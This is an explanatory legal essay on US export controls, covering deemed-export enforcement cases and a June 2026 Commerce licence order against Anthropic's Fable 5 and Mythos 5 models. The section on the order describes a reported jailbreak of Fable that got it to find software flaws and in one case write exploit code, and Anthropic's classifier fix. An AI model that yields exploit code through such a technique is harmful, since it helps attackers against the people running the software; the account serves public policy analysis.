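A request from the NSA has no legal force of its own. Under the EAR, only BIS is responsible for deciding whether the regulations cover an item or activity and what licences it needs. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals were meant as formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that the government was right to make these decisions, but a company's agreement does not give the NSA the legal authority to make them.

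Companies may comply anyway for practical reasons. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in something like "a secret regulatory regime". A company that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model may not want to test whether a request is binding.

The government has ways to turn a request into an obligation. It can classify information, but only if it owns or controls the information, or if the information was produced by or for the government. Research that a company did with its own money and staff does not normally meet that condition. A company that had agreed to restrictions in a government contract would also have to keep to them. NSDD-189 would not help the company in either case, because it covers only federally funded research.

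BIS could use the EAR if the findings are unpublished. ECCN 5E002 on the control list covers technology related to encryption products, including products designed to break encryption. A theorem about a weakness might be too general to fall under this entry, but a detailed method for building such a product could fall under it. A licence exception lets US companies share much of this technology with their own foreign staff. If one of its legal powers fitted the case, BIS could use an is-informed letter to override the exception or to cover unlisted findings.

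Agreeing to the NSA's request may make this easier for BIS. A company that promises not to publish has accepted a restriction for national security reasons, so its work no longer counts as fundamental research under section 734.8. If the company had been preparing to publish its findings openly, it could have argued that they were outside the EAR and discussed them freely with foreign colleagues.

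On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the newer encryption standards. Because they are published, BIS cannot restrict them by letter. The weaknesses described in the joint statement are separate discoveries, and BIS can argue that the EAR apply to the methods as long as the companies keep them secret.

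## How deemed-export rules were enforced before 2026

Before 2026, the US government rarely punished anyone for a deemed export. Most known cases involved drawings or manufacturing know-how for listed hardware. One professor went to prison, but for breaking the arms export rules, not the EAR. Companies that broke the EAR usually paid modest settlements. Ackerman reported in the defence magazine SIGNAL that Commerce fined 14 companies a total of roughly $2.3 million in fiscal years 2004 to 2009, an average of about $164,000 each.

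### United States v. Roth

J. Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, specialising in plasma, or electrically charged gas. In 2004 the Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company, to develop plasma devices for controlling the flight of small military drones. Roth owned a minority stake in the company and worked on the project as a consultant. His former student Daniel Sherman was one of the company's principals.

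According to the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Roth* (2011), Roth had signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase of the project was subject to export controls, and the contract barred foreign nationals from working on it. He still proposed to use two graduate assistants, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Sherman objected, so they split the work. Bonds handled the controlled data at the company, and Dai worked at the university without it.

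The separation did not last. Dai eventually received the project's weekly reports and worked with the Force Stand, a device the team had built to test the technology. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, also had access to the device.

When Dai was close to finishing his doctorate, Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace him. Sherman objected again, and Roth asked the university for support. He told its export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, that the project was military but that its subject was in the public domain. Witherspoon investigated, concluded that the data was controlled, and told Roth. She also warned him not to take anything from the second phase on a coming trip to China, and Sherman got him to promise that he wouldn't.

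Roth flew to China in May 2006 with a printed weekly report, more reports on a flash drive, and a laptop containing a related proposal to the Defense Department's research agency. The proposal included controlled information from Boeing, and nearly every page carried an export-control marking. Nobody opened the files on the drive or the laptop during the trip, but Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

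A jury convicted Roth on 3 September 2008, after a seven-day trial, of one count of conspiracy, fifteen of illegal exports and one of wire fraud for defrauding the university of his honest services, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University of Tennessee Professor Convicted of Arms Export Violations* (2008). The judge said Roth's actions could have caused "harm to the security of the United States" and sentenced him to four years in prison, according to Physics Today's *Arms export law breaker to get prison sentence* (2009).

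The Sixth Circuit upheld Roth's convictions in January 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, according to Export Law Blog's *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal* (2011). Roth began his sentence in 2012 and left prison in February 2015. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* calls his conviction the first for a deemed export. He was also convicted of ordinary exports, because he had carried some of the material to China.

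### Why the research exclusion did not save Roth

ITAR has its own exclusion for fundamental research at universities, as part of its definition of the public domain. The exclusion does not cover government-funded work if the researchers have accepted specific controls on who can see the results. Roth's contract had such a control, a ban on foreign nationals. The EAR's exclusion would not have covered his work either, for much the same reason. Roth's earlier publications on plasma and airflow stayed public, but they did not make the new drone data public.

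On appeal, Roth argued instead that the data had nothing to do with a weapon yet. The plan was to test the technology on a commercially available aircraft before putting it on a military one, and he had left before either happened. The Sixth Circuit held that the arms rules cover every stage of a project whose final goal is a listed military item.

Roth also argued that a violation is wilful only if the defendant knows the item is on the Munitions List, the list of items controlled under the arms rules. The court held that knowing the conduct is unlawful is enough. One earlier decision from another circuit seemed to favour Roth's reading, but most supported the court's.

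Witherspoon's warnings hurt Roth most on the question of wilfulness. The trial judge had told the jury that someone who believes in good faith that an export is lawful does not act wilfully, so a professor whom nobody had warned might well have been acquitted. The same would probably apply to an AI researcher who shared weights in the honest belief that no licence was needed. That belief would be much harder to claim after a letter from BIS requiring a licence.

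Roth argued that he could not have wilfully exported a proposal on his laptop because he had not opened it, but the court found enough evidence that he knew what it contained. So a researcher who flies abroad with a controlled file cannot rely on never having opened it as a defence.

### Intevac's Russian employee

The clearest deemed-export case under the EAR is a settlement with Intevac, a California company, that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) announced in February 2014. Intevac, which had reported its own conduct, paid $115,000 without admitting or denying the charges.

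The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc* sets out five violations. In the first, between January and May 2007, Intevac gave a Russian employee in Santa Clara a login and password that let him view and print drawings and blueprints for a product used to make hard disk drives. These files, stored on a server in Santa Clara, were technology under ECCN 3E001, which BIS controlled for national security reasons.

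On 5 June 2007 Intevac applied for a licence to show the employee the same technology. BIS granted it on 20 September, 107 days later. While the application was pending, Intevac released the technology to him three more times. Each release was a further violation, and the government penalised the company for them even though it later approved his access to the drawings.

The fifth violation was an ordinary export. In May 2010 a Chinese employee at Intevac's subsidiary in Shenzhen logged in to the California server and opened a file containing the technology.

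BIS treated the three releases during the wait as storing technology while knowing of a violation. Orrick's *U.S. Government Penalizes Company for Alleged "Deemed Export"* (2014) called the government's positions on "mere storage" far-reaching. On this theory, if model weights needed a licence, a laboratory that discovered that an unlicensed foreign employee could open them might commit a further violation by leaving them on the server.

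The order also describes the first release mainly in terms of the login. The fifth violation is the only one for which it specifies that someone opened a file. Under BIS's 2016 definitions rule, a company in Intevac's position could argue that the login gave only potential access. That defence would be weak if the employee had read the drawings, and weaker still if the company gave him the password knowing that he would. Intevac settled, so no court ruled on any of this.

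### Other companies and universities

The rule can apply to employees from friendly countries. In an earlier settlement, Ingersoll Machine Tools, an Illinois manufacturer, paid $126,000 after releasing controlled technology for its machines to Indian and Italian nationals.

BIS's cases against universities have mostly been about physical shipments. The University of Massachusetts Lowell settled in 2013 over atmospheric equipment it had sent to Pakistan's space agency, which was on the Entity List. BIS suspended the $100,000 penalty. Princeton paid $54,000 in 2021 for sending samples of animal pathogens to foreign researchers without licences. In 2024, Indiana University settled over shipments of fruit flies carrying genetic material from the poison ricin, and paid no fine.

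Universities release technology to foreign students, but the research exclusion covers much of their work, and a conversation in a laboratory leaves no customs record. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried outreach instead. By the end of fiscal 2023 it had assigned agents to 29 universities whose work put them at higher risk, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*.

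### What a violation can cost

Under ECRA, someone who wilfully breaks the export rules can get up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of a set amount ($374,474 in 2025) and twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also suspend or revoke a company's right to export, which for many companies would be worse than a fine.

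Deemed exports often have no obvious transaction value, because nobody pays anything when an engineer shows a colleague a drawing. The fixed sum and the way BIS counts violations therefore matter more than they do for shipments. If a laboratory let 100 foreign employees copy weights that needed a licence, and BIS counted each copy as a violation, the fixed sums alone would come to about $37 million.

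BIS usually seeks far less than the maximum penalty, especially from companies that come forward. Its guidelines roughly halve the starting penalty when a company voluntarily discloses a violation. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker, reported that it had shipped about $17.1 million worth of silicon wafers to a company on the Entity List. Twice the value of those shipments would have been about $34 million, but the company paid $500,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

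In 2023 BIS clarified that if a company deliberately chose not to disclose a significant possible violation, the agency would count that decision against the company. This matters for deemed exports because often only the employer knows who opened which file.

The biggest penalties have been for sales to restricted customers abroad. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. Cadence, which makes chip-design software and hardware, agreed to a civil penalty of about $95 million in 2025 for supplying a Chinese military university. In 2026, Applied Materials paid $252 million over sales of chipmaking equipment. An ordinary deemed-export mistake might bring a smaller penalty, though BIS could seek a larger one if the case involved an advanced AI model.

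### Licences for foreign staff

The government has historically approved nearly all applications for deemed-export licences. In 2001, Commerce approved 822 and rejected three. Most of the approved licences were for nationals of China and seven other countries of concern, according to GAO, the congressional audit agency. So a Chinese engineer's employer had a lot of paperwork to do but would probably get its licence.

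Those figures are old, and more recent ones mostly combine deemed exports with shipments. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed 37,943 applications of all kinds. It approved 85 percent, returned 13 percent without action and denied 2 percent.

Applications involving China fared worse. BIS and its partner agencies reviewed 5,064 of them in 2022 and denied or returned about 26 percent, according to Shepardson (2023), *US closely scrutinizing export requests to China*. This total includes deemed exports, according to testimony quoted in UrduPoint's *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022*. But it also includes applications to ship goods such as chipmaking machines, so the refusal rate for foreign staff alone could be much lower.

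The average waiting time for all licences grew from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 62 days in 2025. For China, the average was already about 90 days in 2022, compared with 43 for other countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*.

Averages can also obscure long delays for some applications. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), an industry survey, describes some that had been pending for one to two years. More than half the respondents said comparable licences used to take one to three months. The council represents companies that want faster approvals, but BIS's own figures also show a slowdown. Even a two-month wait may be harder for an employer to manage when it leaves a new engineer idle than when it delays a shipment.

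### What the auditors found

Commerce rejected few licence applications, so it relied on licence conditions to keep foreign staff away from technology they were not cleared to see. GAO found in 2002 that Commerce had no effective way of checking whether companies complied with those conditions. In *Export Controls* (2011), GAO reported that people from countries of concern had gained unauthorised access to controlled technology.

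In October 2022, BIS imposed tight new controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them, but exempted deemed exports from the licence requirement. A company in California therefore needed no licence under that rule to show technical files to a Chinese employee there, even if it needed one to send the same files to China.

BIS and the other agencies involved had decided that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that some employees would take the technology home. When BIS asked for public comments, most supported the exemption. Companies worried that without it they would lose experienced staff and be unable to recruit skilled professionals.

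The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) did not dispute that choice, but it criticised BIS for relying partly on companies to track who saw what and for having no programme to test whether the companies' controls worked. BIS pointed to non-disclosure agreements, staff vetting and limits on access, and planned more outreach to companies. It eventually agreed with the auditors' recommendation to do more.

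The 2022 exemption suggests that, before the June 2026 order, the government was willing to trust employers of foreign staff, even for the chips used to train advanced AI models. BIS largely did the same for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The risk of screening too many people out

An employer that hired only US citizens to avoid deemed exports would usually be breaking the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to discriminate in hiring based on citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders. Exceptions exist, such as when a government contract requires citizenship, but the EAR do not require employers to hire only citizens.

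The two sets of rules conflict less than employers sometimes assume. The people protected by this part of the immigration law are not foreign persons under the EAR, so a company has no export-control reason to turn them away.

In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay the Justice Department $365,000 to settle claims that its export compliance process had discriminated against non-citizens. According to the department, GM had required newly hired green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport. GM didn't need the passport, because the green card already established their status under the EAR. GM had also combined its export checks with the separate process of verifying new employees' permission to work.

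GM paid about three times as much for checking people it should not have checked as Intevac did for releasing controlled technology to a Russian employee without a licence.

In August 2023 the department also sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying for jobs because it wrongly believed export law barred it from hiring them. SpaceX denied discriminating. The department dropped the case in 2025, so the case did not settle any legal question.

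The ban on citizenship discrimination does not protect people on temporary work visas, and a company may need a licence before it shows them certain files. But an employer that accepts French visa holders and rejects every Chinese one, whether or not the job involves controlled technology, risks a claim of national-origin discrimination. It is safer to work out which jobs need controlled technology, ask everyone hired for those jobs the same questions, and apply for licences where necessary.

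### Why prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with theft

The best-known criminal case over secret AI technology, that of Linwei Ding, was not a deemed-export case. Ding was a Chinese citizen working as a software engineer at Google. Starting in 2022, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

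In March 2024, prosecutors charged Ding with stealing trade secrets. They later added charges of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of each. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the arrest among its enforcement work, though the charges were not brought under export law.

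Theft charges suited these facts better because the deemed-export rule is mainly aimed at whoever shares the technology. Here that was Google, the victim of the theft, which had given an employee access for work. Prosecutors in a trade-secret case also don't need to identify an ECCN or a licence requirement. They have to prove that the information was secret and valuable, that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant stole it. For espionage, they also have to prove that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would.

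An employee who stole a model's secret weights could face trade-secret charges, whether or not weights count as technology under the EAR. But trade-secret law doesn't help the government when the owner agrees to share them. If a laboratory gave its best weights to a Chinese researcher in Boston, Commerce would need export law to stop the transfer.

### No known penalty for sharing weights

BIS's report for fiscal 2025 lists the year's administrative cases and its criminal convictions, except for two sealed cases. Many concern guns, aircraft parts or electronics. BIS does not describe any of them as a deemed export, and none involves an AI model's weights.

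No penalties for sharing weights are known from other years either, and any are unlikely because BIS never enforced the only control-list entry that named weights. Sending unpublished weights to an embargoed country or a listed company could in theory still have broken the rules. But when BIS wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, no company was known to have contested whether weights count as technology.

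## The June 2026 licence order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

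### How an is-informed letter works

BIS sends an is-informed letter privately to one company. The letter takes effect immediately, without prior public comment, and the company's competitors may never hear about it.

Several sections of Part 744 of the EAR give BIS this power, each for a particular danger, such as missile programmes or military use. To use it, BIS must decide that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk of contributing to that danger.

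According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and often follows them with broader public rules. In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, because of the risk of military use there. The requirement became public when Nvidia disclosed it to investors, and BIS published general rules on advanced chips that October. In April 2025 the government imposed a similar requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion.

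Those requirements covered named products and a limited group of countries. The June 2026 letter also named products but applied worldwide.

### From release to return

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which took a voluntary approach to the same problem. It asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing or mandatory clearance. Agencies had until 1 August to define which models the order covered.

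Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026).

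The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to apply for a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the licence requirement. A lawsuit later alleged that BIS had given Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

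Green-card holders are not foreign persons, so they could legally have gone on using Fable in the United States, although much of the press described the order as a ban on foreign nationals. But the words "any destination worldwide" had no exception for Americans. If using a hosted model is an export, Anthropic needed a licence to let an American use Fable on a trip to Paris.

Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, although the letter did not stop it from serving Americans in the United States. Its foreign staff lost access, as did outside evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

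Over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the department on Monday.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. So for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a licence but not Fable 5, which was the same model with stronger safeguards.

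Lutnick withdrew the rest of the requirement on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos was slower to return. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes restoring Mythos to a set of US organisations and coordinating with the government on access for others, even though the company no longer needed a licence for them.

### Two accounts of what went wrong

Lutnick's letter cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no facts to support it. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest account from the government's side. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

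Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the order as a reluctant last resort. A senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

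Anthropic said someone had found a narrow technique that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model.

Anthropic later reviewed Amazon's report with the government and tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, older models.

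These results make the "cyber weapon" description hard to accept, at least for what the Amazon researchers obtained. They are weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have obtained by developing the method further. Anthropic also chose the tests and had an interest in the result.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, Commerce had shut down a model whose original safeguards its own experts later rated highly.

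It is harder to establish whether Anthropic refused to act. The person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted Anthropic on Friday, the day of the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had only hours to consider any request. But the administration may have contacted it earlier through other channels, and neither side has published the exchange.

### The military-intelligence ground

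The letter's first legal basis was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, part of the controls BIS created in January 2021. The section lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence end use or end user. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists the countries concerned as Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela.

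A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of those countries' armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Their civilian intelligence agencies come under a different section. GRU hackers have carried out some of the most damaging cyberattacks on record, and they could use a model that is good at finding software flaws. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS's finding a factual basis.

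This supports a licence requirement for Russia and the other named countries. It is much less clear that it supports one for Canada.

Commerce's best argument depends on the word "diversion". Anyone can open an account with a hosted model, and someone in Toronto can share a password with an officer in Moscow or resell access to him. Commerce could argue that if Anthropic can't tell who its users are, every foreign account carries some risk of diversion. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export attorney, finds the case for acting first persuasive. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious response was to stop access immediately and argue about the technical details later.

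I don't think the text stretches that far.

Almost any export carries some risk of diversion, so if a small risk were enough, the list of countries would restrict nothing. An American's account can also be stolen or resold, so anonymity does not explain why foreigners in particular had to lose access. The anonymity argument also doesn't apply to Anthropic's foreign employees, because the company knew their identities.

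The word "specific" is a further difficulty because it describes the exports, not the products. Commerce could answer that it had specified two models, but a requirement that covers every export of a product to every country specifies only the product.

The licensing procedure also suggests that BIS wrote the section for narrower cases. An applicant must provide everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. If Anthropic had applied on behalf of a Canadian engineer on its staff, it would have had no such user to describe, and BIS would still have presumed denial.

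### The emerging-technology ground

The second basis, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), has no list of countries and allows Commerce to impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export". An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. But BIS had already added emerging technologies to the control list by regulation, so only the use of a letter was new.

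The power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" of the same section. That subsection of the U.S. Code requires the Defense, Energy and State Departments, among others, to take part in identifying the technology. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed it, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. The process must also include a public notice and comment period.

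No public record shows that the government had identified Fable, Mythos or frontier models in general in this way. Commerce could cite a November 2018 notice on emerging technologies, in which BIS included neural networks and deep learning among its examples. But BIS was asking for comments on what the government should identify and how, and it published the notice years before models like these existed.

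Commerce might also argue that "interim" controls are for the period before identification is complete. This would make practical sense, since the government may need to control a dangerous technology before a comment period ends. But the wording weakens this argument, because interim controls are listed as one way to control technology that the government has already identified.

Even for identified technology, the Secretary must consider restricted countries and likely uses and users when setting the level of control. This rule allows a worldwide requirement, but Commerce would need to show that it had considered a narrower one. Congress also allowed, but did not require, the Secretary to exempt ordinary sales of finished products to customers, which describes most use of Fable fairly well.

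Congress also barred Commerce from using this power over technology described in 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" such as books and films from economic sanctions. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this as a limit that sanctions law has and the EAR lack, which is true of most of the EAR but not of this power. Whether a hosted model or its answers count as informational materials is an open question.

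Citing both provisions together does not solve these problems. Commerce could send a letter under section 744.22(b) without identifying an emerging technology, but only for risks connected to the named countries. It could use section 4817 to cover all countries, but only after identifying the technology. Under either provision, Commerce still had to show that giving someone access to a hosted model is an export.

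### What Commerce told Congress

On 18 June, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and whether other models had the same capability. They also wanted to know whether Commerce had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to act, and what would persuade the department to lift the requirement.

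They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies. They cited § 4817(b)(2)(B) for this requirement, but it is in § 4817(a)(2)(C). They requested a reply by 26 June, which turned out to be the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, but they don't have to approve is-informed letters.

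That answer is reasonable for section 744.22(b), which mentions only BIS, but incomplete for section 4817. Other agencies may not have had to approve the letter, but they did have to help identify the technology beforehand, and Kessler's reported testimony doesn't mention any such process.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI.

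### Legion's lawsuit

The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software to help lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The company sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Lutnick was among the named defendants, and Anthropic was not a party to the case.

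According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Legion said that no export classification covered access to hosted models, and that all frontier models could review code for vulnerabilities. It also raised the informational-materials argument. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

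A customer that sues over an order addressed to its supplier has to show that the government caused its loss. Legion therefore stressed that Anthropic had made no independent decision to cut it off. Its Canadian developers strengthened this argument because the order applied to them directly, whereas its American staff lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from the users the order covered. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A court requires irreparable harm, among other things, before it grants an early injunction.

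Legion dropped the case after access returned. It might have been able to continue, since courts sometimes rule on a withdrawn policy that the government could easily bring back, and Lutnick had reserved the right to do so. But a small company had little to gain from paying to argue this once it had the model again. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

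### What a court could have decided

Legion's case would have been difficult even if it had continued. People who challenge a federal agency's decision usually rely on the APA, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. But the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts functions exercised under ECRA from the APA's rules on rulemaking and judicial review, with two exceptions that do not help a company in Legion's position.

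A challenger can still argue that an order is *ultra vires*, meaning that the agency had no power to issue it. This is much harder to prove than an ordinary APA claim. The challenger generally has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers by violating a clear and mandatory command in the statute, not just that it probably misread the law.

Two companies brought this kind of challenge against Commerce in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that would have heard an appeal in Legion's case, and both lost. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a spinning mill in Xinjiang challenged Commerce's decision to put it on the Entity List over allegations of forced labour. The court refused to order a preliminary injunction. In *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx objected to strict liability for helping customers break export rules. The court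 relied partly on deference to the executive on national security, according to Justia.

Under this standard, some of the best objections to the June order would have mattered little. Anthropic's test results suggest that the order was disproportionate, but a court reviewing only Commerce's power would not normally reweigh the evidence. Legion also could not have won simply by showing that Commerce had treated Anthropic differently from its competitors.

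The argument that hosted access is not an export would also have been weaker than in an ordinary case. Commerce's reading conflicts with years of BIS guidance, but guidance is not a statutory command. Legion would have had to show that ECRA's definition of "export" clearly excludes access to a hosted model, and Commerce could have replied that the word "release" is open to interpretation.

Legion's best claim under ECRA was probably that Commerce had skipped the identification process. Congress required notice and comment in section 4817 itself, so the exemption from the APA does not remove that requirement. If Commerce did skip the process, it violated a fairly clear instruction from Congress.

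But winning that point would have defeated only one of the letter's two grounds. Commerce could still have relied on section 744.22(b), whose list of countries is set by regulation, not statute, so BIS could have quickly amended it to cover more countries without public comment. Courts are also reluctant to second-guess the government's view of where a product might end up.

Courts do not readily read a statute like ECRA as barring constitutional claims, so a challenger who could show that the order restricted speech, or punished Anthropic for its views, would not have had to meet the ultra vires standard.

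### What the withdrawal left in place

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That wording implies that one had been required until then. Commerce did not concede that hosted access falls outside the export rules, or that its two legal grounds had been too narrow for a worldwide order.

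Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

The company went further in its own list, promising the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to set up teams to work on the government's priorities and to provide computing power for official testing.

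Most of this resembles the voluntary cooperation that Executive Order 14409 asked for. But Anthropic made these commitments while Commerce was deciding whether to let it sell its best model, and Commerce kept the option of stopping sales again. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's process.

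OpenAI had already accepted a restriction without any known letter. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly lifted the ban on Mythos, it said it had previewed its next models, the GPT-5.6 generation, to the government. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release in the following weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

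This restriction was in one way broader than the order against Anthropic, because it excluded most Americans as well as foreigners. Export law could not have required that, since serving an American customer inside the United States is not an export on any theory. The government requested the restriction and got it two weeks after the Anthropic order had shown what it might do to a company that disagreed.

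No later is-informed letter to an AI developer appears to have become public. That is only weak evidence that BIS has not sent one, because BIS does not publish these letters, and a developer that received one before releasing a model would not need to explain it to customers.

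## What courts have held about code as speech

Several courts have treated code as speech, but no appeals court ruling now in force holds that requiring an export licence for code violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. An appeals court did hold this in Daniel Bernstein's case against the Justice Department, but the ruling lost its legal force the same year.

### The 1978 memo and the law of prior restraint

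In 1978, the year after Joseph Meyer's letter alarmed cryptographers, President Carter's science adviser asked the Justice Department whether the arms export rules could lawfully restrict their work. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional because it imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas without meaningful safeguards.

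A prior restraint is a government order or licensing scheme that stops speech before it happens, and courts presume it is invalid. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, however, a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped that case a few months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere.

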